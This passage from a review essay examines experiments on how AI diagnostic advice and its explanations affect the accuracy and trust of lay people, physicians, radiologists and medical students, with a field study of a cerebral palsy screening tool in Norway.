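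The same doctors made poor use of good advice. A physician who copied every prediction would have been right about 80 percent of the time, but those in the experiment were right 33 percent of the time with their first diagnosis and about 60 percent when all three of their diagnoses counted. Some of this was reasonable caution, since they could not know that the team had picked photographs on which the AI did well. Without that selection, the model was right about half the time, and copying it would have been a worse idea. But an assessment that credits doctors for resisting wrong advice should also count rejecting correct advice against them.

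Free text had one clear benefit for physicians. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with free text. Xu and colleagues think physicians treated the text with caution and so thought harder about the case. This is the reverse of what happened to lay people when the AI was wrong, and it is probably the study's strongest sign that the two groups used the text differently. But a correlation from a small group is unstable, and other physicians would need to show the same pattern before a hospital relied on it.

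### How much of the difference is expertise

Xu and colleagues call the two experiments "not directly comparable". Besides the participants' training, the experiments differed in the diseases, the form of the answer, the AI, the lesson beforehand and the instructions to GPT-4V, which wrote one kind of text for lay people and another for doctors. The difference in unaided accuracy matters most, because unaided accuracy determines how far a participant's accuracy can fall.

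Suppose lay people and physicians both adopt the AI's answer in 40 percent of the cases where it disagrees with them, whether the AI is right or wrong. Their accuracy would change as follows.

| | Lay people, 69.7% right alone | Physicians, 11.5% right alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +12.1 points | +35.4 points |
| AI wrong | −27.9 points | −4.6 points |

Lay people and physicians behave identically by construction, so the difference between their columns does not show that lay people are more gullible or physicians more resilient. Physicians start out wrong nearly nine times in ten, which leaves them few correct answers to lose to bad advice. With so few physicians in each condition, the experiment could hardly distinguish a fall of 4.6 points from no fall.

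Accuracy also doesn't reflect cases where a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another because the AI suggested it. In the study by Groh and colleagues, the accuracy of primary care physicians' first diagnosis fell by only 1.2 points when the AI was wrong, which was not significant. But when all their own diagnoses were wrong as well, primary care physicians made the AI's wrong suggestion their first choice 14 percent of the time, and dermatologists did so 10 percent of the time. After such a switch, a patient may get treatment for a different wrong disease.

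Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. They report that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They also compared how many people in each group were "deferential", meaning right only in cases where the AI was right. Physicians were less often deferential than students, by 6.7 points (p = 0.037), as were people who knew more about skin disease. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, treats this as evidence that resilience grows with clinical experience.

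That measure is weak evidence of deference, because it also counts people who simply did not know the diagnosis. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5 percent of the time will miss both of the cases the AI got wrong 78 percent of the time (0.885²), and will count as deferential. If students were right only 8 percent of the time, the figure would be 85 percent. A gap of more than six points could therefore appear between two groups that never looked at the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people started with lower accuracy, since weak performers are more likely to meet the definition whether or not they follow the AI. The problem is milder among lay people, because somebody who is right 70 percent of the time would miss both cases only about 9 percent of the time.

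*Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) found that a faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts. Participants sorted lesions into seven categories instead of naming a disease unprompted, so more of them presumably started with a correct answer that the AI could lead them to change.

It is still likely that knowledge helps. A physician who has seen hundreds of cases of eczema can compare the AI's answer with their own, as the entomologists could with insects, and the confidence result fits this. But the study does not show how large the advantage is. The obvious next experiment would give lay people, students and physicians the same photographs of moles, with the same AI and the same text. Each person would need to see enough wrong predictions for the researchers to calculate how often people abandon a right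 answer, a measure used in several of the earlier reliance experiments. Researchers have tested lay people and doctors on the same skin images before. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies, two of which included lay people, though it left them out of its pooled results.

### Judging before or after the advice

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's output. Some judged the photograph alone and then again with the AI. Others saw the AI's output from the start, answered, and then reconsidered with the output hidden. Having everyone answer twice made the effort more equal between the two conditions.

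According to the paper's abstract, people who saw the AI first did worse when it was wrong, and the paper calls this "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI and Zewe both repeat that seeing the AI first makes people more deferential. The detailed results are much weaker, and final accuracy hardly depended on the order. Lay people who judged first were 0.5 points more accurate (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6), so a large effect on accuracy is unlikely. Physicians who judged first were 2.0 points less accurate (−9.1 to 5.0), which leaves room for a sizeable effect in either direction.

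Comparing final answers is not quite fair, since one group gave them with the AI on the screen and the other without it. The team's statistical models also allow a comparison of the answers people gave while they could see the AI, and these differ by less than one point in either group.

The main evidence for having people judge before they see the AI is the share of deferential people. Seeing the AI first raised this share by an average of 8.4 points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians who had free text. None of these increases was significant once the team controlled for differences between participants. Order made practically no difference for physicians who saw only the prediction. The measure also has the flaw described above.

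The direction does agree with the experiment on veterinary radiologists, who followed both right and wrong advice less often when they had to answer first. This may be why order so rarely affects average accuracy, since people who hold on to their first answers keep the bad ones as well as the good ones. Whether a clinic should make doctors commit first depends on how good its AI is compared with its doctors. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time and the physicians are right 11.5 percent of the time, a rule that discourages deference would make little sense.

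Smaller features of the interface can matter more. After each suggestion, Groh and colleagues gave doctors three buttons, which made the suggestion the top diagnosis, added it to the list, or ignored it. Half of the doctors saw the buttons in that order and half in reverse. When the button for changing the top diagnosis came last, doctors pressed it 9 percentage points less often. Primary care physicians then put the right disease first 7 points less often, a drop almost as large as the 9-point gain from the weaker AI. An experiment that tests explanations with only one arrangement of buttons may be measuring the effect of that arrangement.

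### What a photograph leaves out

Xu and colleagues chose skin conditions partly for their ecological validity, and in some respects the choice is good. People photograph their moles and ask a search engine about them, and patients send photographs to their doctors with hardly any explanation. A still image on a screen therefore resembles something that both lay people and primary care physicians might face in real life.

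Participants in the experiment judged strangers' skin, and no one's health depended on their answers. But a person worried about her own mole may know that it has grown since the summer, which is the E in the ABCDE rule and which no single photograph can show. She can also feel whether it is raised and compare it with her other moles. Her decision is different too, because she has to decide whether to see a doctor, and telling a melanoma from a nevus is only one way to do that.

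The photographs were also unlike the ones people take. The team used clear images with diagnoses that experts had confirmed, by biopsy for example. If doctors had biopsied many of the moles, they had already looked suspicious to somebody, and people's own photographs would include far more obviously harmless ones. *Man, Machine, or Both?* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an editorial on skin cancer diagnosis, makes the same criticism of such studies in general, noting that their lesions have already been "selected, cropped, and confirmed", while a doctor sees them unselected and in imperfect light.

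Physicians lost even more information than lay people did when they saw only images. A doctor who suspects Lyme disease asks about tick bites, and a doctor who suspects eczema asks how long the patient has had the rash and whether it itches. Without this information, even the dermatologists in the experiment by Groh and colleagues named the right disease among their three diagnoses only 38 percent of the time. This low accuracy affects the conclusion about physicians' resilience to wrong advice. In a consultation, physicians would be right more often before they saw the AI's advice, so wrong advice could turn more correct diagnoses into incorrect ones, but physicians would also have better grounds for rejecting it. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

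Primary care physicians can also do more than diagnose. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, they said they would refer the patient to a dermatologist in 28 percent of cases and order a biopsy in 7 percent. A physician who names the wrong disease but sends the patient to the right specialist has done most of her job. If an AI persuades a physician to skip the referral, the mistake may not show up in her diagnostic accuracy.

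Researchers can test AI help with patients, and four of the 12 studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed took place in clinical settings. Two of these, both in Korea, randomly assigned 576 and 285 patients with suspected skin cancer to an ordinary examination or one with AI help. Doctors examined each patient and recorded up to three diagnoses, and in the AI group they could then revise them. But the AIs in all four clinical studies supplied only diagnoses or scores. The two studies that included any explanation showed doctors similar images and had them judge stored cases. None of the 12 tested whether a heatmap or a paragraph of text changes what a doctor does for a patient in person.

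In practice, Columbia DBMI describes patients who come to the doctor convinced of a chatbot's verdict, so that the doctor has to find the right diagnosis and also talk them out of the wrong one. Xu and colleagues average together two kinds of error that have different consequences here. Someone whom the AI has wrongly told that a mole is a melanoma will probably go to a doctor, who can correct the mistake after some fear and an appointment, but someone whom it has wrongly told that a melanoma is a mole, with three plausible bullet points in support, may see no reason to go.

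## Chest images, cancer risk scores and clinical practice: studies with medical users

In the dermatology study, lay people and physicians did different tasks, so Xu and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap between the two groups came from medical knowledge. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a team at Harvard used teaching to avoid this problem. It recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, and made sure each group knew something the other did not.

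### Teaching students what doctors do not know

The team taught both groups to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys, but taught only the students to tell male monarchs from females by the black spots on the male's hindwings. It gave no lesson on the chest X-rays, which only the doctors had learned to read. This design separates the effect of knowledge from the effect of profession. If doctors react to explanations as they do because they are doctors, they should react the same way to explanations about butterflies. If knowledge is what matters, students who have just learned about butterflies should react like doctors looking at X-rays.

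For each subject, participants classified four images on their own. They then saw an explanation of a model's prediction for each image and said whether they would recommend the model to a company or regulator, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The explanation highlighted part of the image, either where an expert would look or somewhere irrelevant. It also included a score between 0 and 1 for explanation correctness, meaning how well the explanation matched the model's behaviour on slightly altered versions of the image.

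The team drew the highlighting in Adobe Illustrator, made up scores close to 0 or 1, and told participants that every model was 97 percent accurate, a figure it also invented. The table shows how much each part of the explanation changed the average rating.

| Participants and subject | Highlighting in the right place instead of the wrong one | High correctness score instead of a low one |
|---|---|---|
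| Doctors, X-rays | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Students after a lesson, butterfly sexes | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Students, X-rays | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Doctors without a lesson, butterfly sexes | +0.1 | +0.6 |

People who knew the subject cared about where the highlighting fell, whether they had learned it in medical school or a few minutes earlier, while those who didn't know the subject ignored the highlighting. One student said they relied on the score for the lungs because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

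The team concludes that experts base their trust on whether an explanation matches what they know, and lay people on whether it is correct. The evidence for the claim about experts is strong, but the evidence for the claim about lay people is much weaker. The team ran 36 tests and lowered its significance threshold accordingly (0.05/36 is about 0.0014, which the paper misprints as 0.0001). Only one of the four tests of how lay people responded to the score met that threshold, and the "lay people" in that test were doctors looking at images of butterflies. On X-rays, the students responded to the score less than the doctors did.

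The description of who counted as a lay person is also puzzling. The team writes that it kept only people who had misclassified all four images. Someone guessing between two answers would do that one time in 16, so only one or two of the 22 students should have remained for the X-rays. But the published averages fit groups of 22 students and 20 doctors, so the team probably used a looser rule, such as dropping people who got everything right.

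The team calls the experts' reaction a cognitive bias, but only part of it is one. If the correctness score is high and the highlighting falls on the patient's shoulder, the model relies on the shoulder, and a doctor is right to reject the model. If the score is close to 0, the highlighting misdescribes the model, so its position should not affect the doctor's rating. Doctors still rated models 1.1 points higher when such highlighting fell in the right place. The taught students made the same mistake by almost the same margin.

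### Is a short lesson like medical school?

The similarity between taught students and doctors is encouraging for researchers who want lay participants to stand in for specialists. However, the team had picked an X-ray task that was as easy for doctors as the butterfly task was for students. Lobar pneumonia appears as a white patch in one lobe of the lung and a collapsed lung as a darker region, so a single visible sign is enough to decide the answer, as it is with the butterflies. The result therefore covers the part of medical expertise that consists of applying simple rules.

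Much of radiology does not work like that. In the fracture experiment described earlier, novices who practised on 1,280 hip X-rays were still worse on average than radiologists who were just starting their training. A real patient may also have both conditions, or neither, or something that looks like one of them. A student who has learned the rule about black spots doesn't know when it fails, whereas an experienced doctor has seen exceptions and can suspect when a case is one.

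The lesson also came immediately before the test, so the students had the relevant feature fresh in their minds and may have thought the researchers wanted them to use it. The study measured whether people would recommend a model after seeing one image, and does not show whether they would follow its advice about a patient.

### A cancer risk in two formats

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) also compared people with and without medical training, giving both groups the same material. They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms, age and other risk factors. The participants were 94 members of the general public and 69 medical students in Britain, with an average age of 22.

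Each participant read four short descriptions of fictitious patients. One patient, Joyce Acorn, is 65, smokes 20 cigarettes a day, and has indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimated her risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer at 31.9 percent. Participants then saw one of three explanations.

The simplest method, Occlusion-1, replaces one fact about Joyce with the value for a healthy 40-year-old woman and calculates how far her risk falls. Her risk would fall by 30.8 percentage points, to 1.1 percent, without the difficulty swallowing, and by 28.7 points, to 3.2 percent, if she were 40. The six figures that participants saw add up to 108 points, over three times her actual risk, because the risk factors compound one another and removing any of the main ones removes most of the risk. SHAP, the method that the Kraków team used for mushrooms, avoids this double counting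 by averaging over many combinations of features, but the resulting number doesn't correspond to any question a patient would be likely to ask.

The team showed SHAP as a bar chart, and Occlusion-1 either as a bar chart or as text. Each participant saw the SHAP chart for two patients and one version of Occlusion-1 for the other two, and rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it.

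| Explanation | Public: understanding | Public: trust | Medical students: understanding | Medical students: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, chart | 5.62 | 4.82 | 6.18 | below 5.66 |
| Occlusion-1, chart | 5.49 | 5.06 | 6.81 | 6.03 |
| Occlusion-1, text | 6.55 | 5.41 | 6.73 | 5.66 |

(The paper prints 6.73 for the students' trust in the SHAP chart. This repeats another figure and contradicts the statement that this chart had the lowest trust in both groups.)

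Both groups felt they understood the text better than the SHAP chart. The public also found the text clearer than a chart of the same numbers, whereas the students rated the two about equally. The public trusted the text significantly more than the SHAP chart, and the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart. Rago and colleagues had expected participants to prefer the simpler method whatever its format, and suspect that they mostly preferred text. The researchers did not write a text version of SHAP because they saw no way to make one both faithful and readable, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the method from that of the format.

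The ratings are weak evidence of actual understanding. The team also asked participants to pick the correct definition of the percentages from four options, where guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Converted from odds, the public chose correctly about 32 percent of the time for SHAP and 24 percent for Occlusion-1, and the students 24 and 39 percent. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was clearly above chance, even though the correct option closely resembled a sentence on the previous page.

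The text was also easy to misread. It said that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%", which could be taken to mean that the risk had risen from about 24% to 32%, when it had risen from about 1% to 32%.

The participants did not decide whether to refer Joyce to a specialist, which is the decision a GP would want QCancer's help with. Rago and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which British GPs saw the algorithm's estimate after making up their minds. The estimate changed how inclined they were to refer the patient 26 percent of the time but reversed their decision only 3 percent of the time. In a follow-up, a chart of the features' weights improved neither the GPs' trust in the algorithm nor their use of it. A difference of half a point in medical students' ratings may therefore not affect referrals.

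### Radiologists and three kinds of advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues measured the decisions of 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients and typed the diagnoses in their own words. For each patient, they saw a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images.

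The advice came from a 2024 version of GPT-4, which was already old when the experiment took place in late 2025. One group of radiologists had no AI. Another saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. A third saw a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible conditions in order of likelihood with a short justification for each. The last group saw a chain-of-thought explanation, in which the model set out its reasons step by step. The team left the model's mistakes in the advice.

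| Advice | Radiologists | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points | How often radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – | – |
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% (80% counting the whole list) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Only the step-by-step explanations produced a clear gain. They outperformed the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. No group of radiologists did as well as the AI alone.

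Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step format helped radiologists check the reasoning, accept good advice and reject bad advice. Stefan Feuerriegel, who led the research, says in LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), "A good AI answer is not just correct, but verifiable." Consistent with this, radiologists who saw the list repeated the AI's wrong diagnoses more than twice as often as those who saw the step-by-step format. The team suggests that seeing five options makes doctors feel that the list is complete.

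Radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses when they could read the AI's reasoning than when they could read almost none, so better error detection does not explain the 7.2-point difference from the single-diagnosis condition. Part of the difference arose because the AI did better when the team asked it to reason step by step. It got 16 of 20 diagnoses right instead of 15, and one case is worth up to 5 points. Radiologists also accepted right diagnoses with faulty step-by-step explanations 94 percent of the time, against 81 percent for right diagnoses with faulty short ones. That improved their scores but hardly suggests careful checking.

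The team tried to remove the AI's own accuracy from the comparison in two ways, with different results. A statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right still favoured the step-by-step format over both others. The second analysis included only the patients for whom the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists then scored 78 percent without AI, 90 percent with the single diagnosis, 96 percent with the list and 94 percent with the steps, so the step-by-step format no longer had an advantage. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight patients. With scores so high, the AI must have been right about nearly all of them, so this analysis can't show whether explanations help doctors catch errors.

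Specialisation made little difference. The 57 general radiologists gained most from the step-by-step format, though its lead over the single diagnosis was borderline (p = 0.0504 in a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one). The 66 radiologists with a subspecialty, such as abdominal imaging, gained 13.0 points over specialists without AI on cases that matched their subspecialty, close to the 12.2 points for the whole sample. Some radiologists ticked both categories, so the groups overlap. Since every participant was a radiologist, these results show only that the ranking of formats held across types of radiologist.

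The analysis left out 55 of the 156 people who agreed to take part, mostly because they did not finish. If long explanations led less patient radiologists to quit, those who stayed may have been more careful than average.

### Why the radiologists gained and the primary care physicians did not

In the dermatology study, physicians with free text did 8.1 points worse than those with the prediction alone. In the radiology study, physicians with step-by-step text did 7.2 points better than those with a single diagnosis. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals of −20.7 to +4.4 points for dermatology and +0.3 to +14.2 for radiology. Both results would be consistent with a true gain of two points from written reasons.

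If the difference is real, the AI's overall accuracy is unlikely to explain it, since the AI was right about 80 percent of the time in both studies. But Xu and colleagues kept the predictions the same and varied only the explanation, whereas Spitzer and colleagues changed the AI's answers along with the format. The change in answers alone may account for a good part of the radiologists' gain.

The format may also explain the difference. In dermatology, GPT-4V had to defend a diagnosis that another model had made, while in radiology GPT-4 produced both the diagnosis and the reasons. But the two formats may differ less than this suggests, because the step-by-step example in Spitzer and colleagues' paper gives the diagnosis first and then lists findings that support it.

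The most likely reason is the task, though nobody has tested this. The radiologists had a written description as well as images, and in the printed example the description stated what the scan showed: a mass behind the eye, many masses in the liver and diseased vertebrae. They could check the AI's reasons against that text, as students could with law school questions. The physicians in dermatology had only a photograph.

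Baseline skill probably matters too. Xu told Zewe that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. That describes radiologists better than it does the primary care physicians, who put the right disease first only 11.5 percent of the time on their own. Radiologists without AI were right 78 percent of the time on the patients in the matched analysis, so their overall accuracy was above 30 percent even if they missed everyone else.

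Medical training alone does not protect people from persuasive text. In *Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024), 85 doctors and medical students judged whether an AI was right about findings on chest X-rays. All had learned to read such images, but they did not have to be radiologists. Text explanations made them rely too much on the AI. Adding a heatmap, which showed where to look for the supposed findings, reduced this overreliance.

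### Nine infants in Trondheim

In all of these experiments, researchers had chosen the explanations beforehand. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed a team that did not know which explanations to show. Over 18 months, the team introduced an AI system to clinicians at a Norwegian hospital who assess infants for cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder. The system estimates an infant's risk from a three-minute video. Clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two years old, and they rely heavily on what one of them called a "gut feeling".

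The developers assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations from methods such as SHAP or Grad-CAM. When the developers first asked them, the clinicians could not say what they needed from a system they had never used. So the developers showed them only the prediction and waited for questions.

The AI gave the first infant a risk of 1 percent, and the clinicians agreed and shrugged. It gave the second infant the same risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried and had decided to call the child back in three months. Hanne, a specialist in cerebral palsy, asked to see what in the video the model had based its estimate on, to find out whether she and the model were "thinking alike".

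The developers then watched the clinicians at work. When three of the clinicians disagreed about an infant, one replayed the same ten seconds of video, almost without speaking, until the others saw what she saw. This gave the developers the idea of graphing the AI's risk estimate for every five seconds of video. With the third infant, the graph rose in the last 30 seconds. Hanne and a colleague replayed them, noticed a clenched fist, and explained that without other signs it was usually a coincidence.

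The explainable AI specialist on the team was surprised that nobody demanded more. The developers later realised that they had felt responsible for the system and wanted to know which patterns it had learned, and had assumed that the clinicians wanted the same. The graph shows clinicians where to look, not how the model works, and they already know how to judge what they find.

Chen and colleagues saw lay people check an AI against their own intuition in much the same way, but a lay person could replay these five seconds of video and still not know whether the fist mattered.

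Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians who see the AI flag a moment they find suspicious may conclude that it reasons as they do, although the graph is no evidence of that. When the AI disagrees with them, they may assume that they are the ones who are wrong. For the eighth infant, the AI gave a risk of 76 percent, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She rewatched the video and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians kept to their conclusion but decided to watch the infant more closely. The paper gives no later diagnosis, so it is unclear whether the AI drew attention to a real problem or caused needless worry.

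The study shows what three clinicians found useful, not what improves diagnosis. Two of its authors were also informants, and the hospital and university may profit from the system. The other two authors collected and analysed the data to limit any resulting bias.

### What written cases leave out

The radiology experiment was designed to be realistic. Its participants were practising specialists who diagnosed real patients in their own words, and they received no bonus for right answers because hospitals do not pay per diagnosis. But recruiting radiologists makes only the participants realistic, and Spitzer and colleagues write that only field experiments can establish ecological validity in routine care.

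The clinicians who assessed infants in Trondheim worked under conditions that written cases leave out. When they were uncertain, they usually scheduled another appointment, whereas participants given a written case must make a diagnosis immediately. The clinicians also resolved doubts together in front of a screen, while participants in experiments work alone. Hanne, one of the clinicians, stressed that she would be accountable for the decision and therefore wanted to be able to judge each prediction for herself, whereas participants in an online survey are not accountable to a patient for a wrong diagnosis.

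The radiologists also had at least ten seconds per case and no upper limit, so they could read a step-by-step explanation of nearly 190 words for every patient. In practice, a radiologist with a full list of scans might read only the first line. Sporsem and colleagues warn that replaying video takes longer than accepting a number, which may disappoint managers who bought the AI to save time.

The mix of patients may matter most. The 20 radiology cases came from a teaching series in a medical journal, so every patient had something worth diagnosing. In the Norwegian screening programme, nine out of ten infants do not have cerebral palsy, and most of a clinician's work is deciding that nothing is wrong. LMU University Hospital warns that a list of five diagnoses may stop doctors from considering others in "rare or complex cases", but Spitzer and colleagues left out very rare diagnoses, so their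 experiment offers the least evidence on such cases.

Random sampling would not easily fix this. If one scan in 100 shows a rare disease, a radiologist who reads 20 scans has only an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.99²⁰). Researchers who want to know how explanations affect the diagnosis of rare diseases have to add cases deliberately, and then the mix of scans no longer resembles a normal day's work.

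### What field studies cannot isolate

Researchers who run controlled experiments can reply that the Trondheim study, though realistic, cannot show what effect the graph had. It had no comparison group. The developers changed the interface between infants, so the clinicians never used one version for long. To protect the infants, the team could show predictions only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, so the study could not measure their effect on those decisions. The AI and the clinicians clearly disagreed about only one infant in nine. At that rate, a study would have to follow about 450 infants to observe 50 disagreements.

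An experiment can also give doctors wrong advice on purpose to see whether they notice, which a hospital cannot do. In *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, Prinster and Mahmood (2024) studied 220 physicians and varied whether the AI's advice was right, which type of explanation came with it, and the AI's confidence level.

Kayser and colleagues isolated the effect of the explanation especially well. Participants thought they were using four different AI systems, which explained their output with text, a heatmap, both or neither, but all four used the same image classifier. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each system. The team randomised the order of the systems and enforced breaks to limit carry-over and fatigue. They set the AI's accuracy at 70 percent and chose cases so that explanations ranged evenly from medically sound to poor.

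This let the team study combinations that would rarely occur often enough in a clinic. Poor explanations of right answers made the doctors and students do worse. When the AI was wrong, medically sound explanations misled them, while poor ones helped them notice the error. The Linz team had found similar effects with reassuring and concerning explanations of mushrooms, but here radiologists had rated the explanations and the participants had medical training. As in the mushroom study, though, the average benefit of each format applies only to the mix of cases the team chose.

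Recorded cases offer a compromise, like the one Hammond suggested for weather forecasters. The Norwegian researchers had collected 557 videos of infants over 17 years. Clinicians at other hospitals could assess a random sample of the infants whose videos were not used to train the model, seeing the graph for half of them. The researchers could then compare these assessments with the children's later diagnoses. This would isolate the graph's effect and keep the usual share of healthy infants. It would not show whether clinicians still replay the flagged seconds after a year of using the system on a busy ward.
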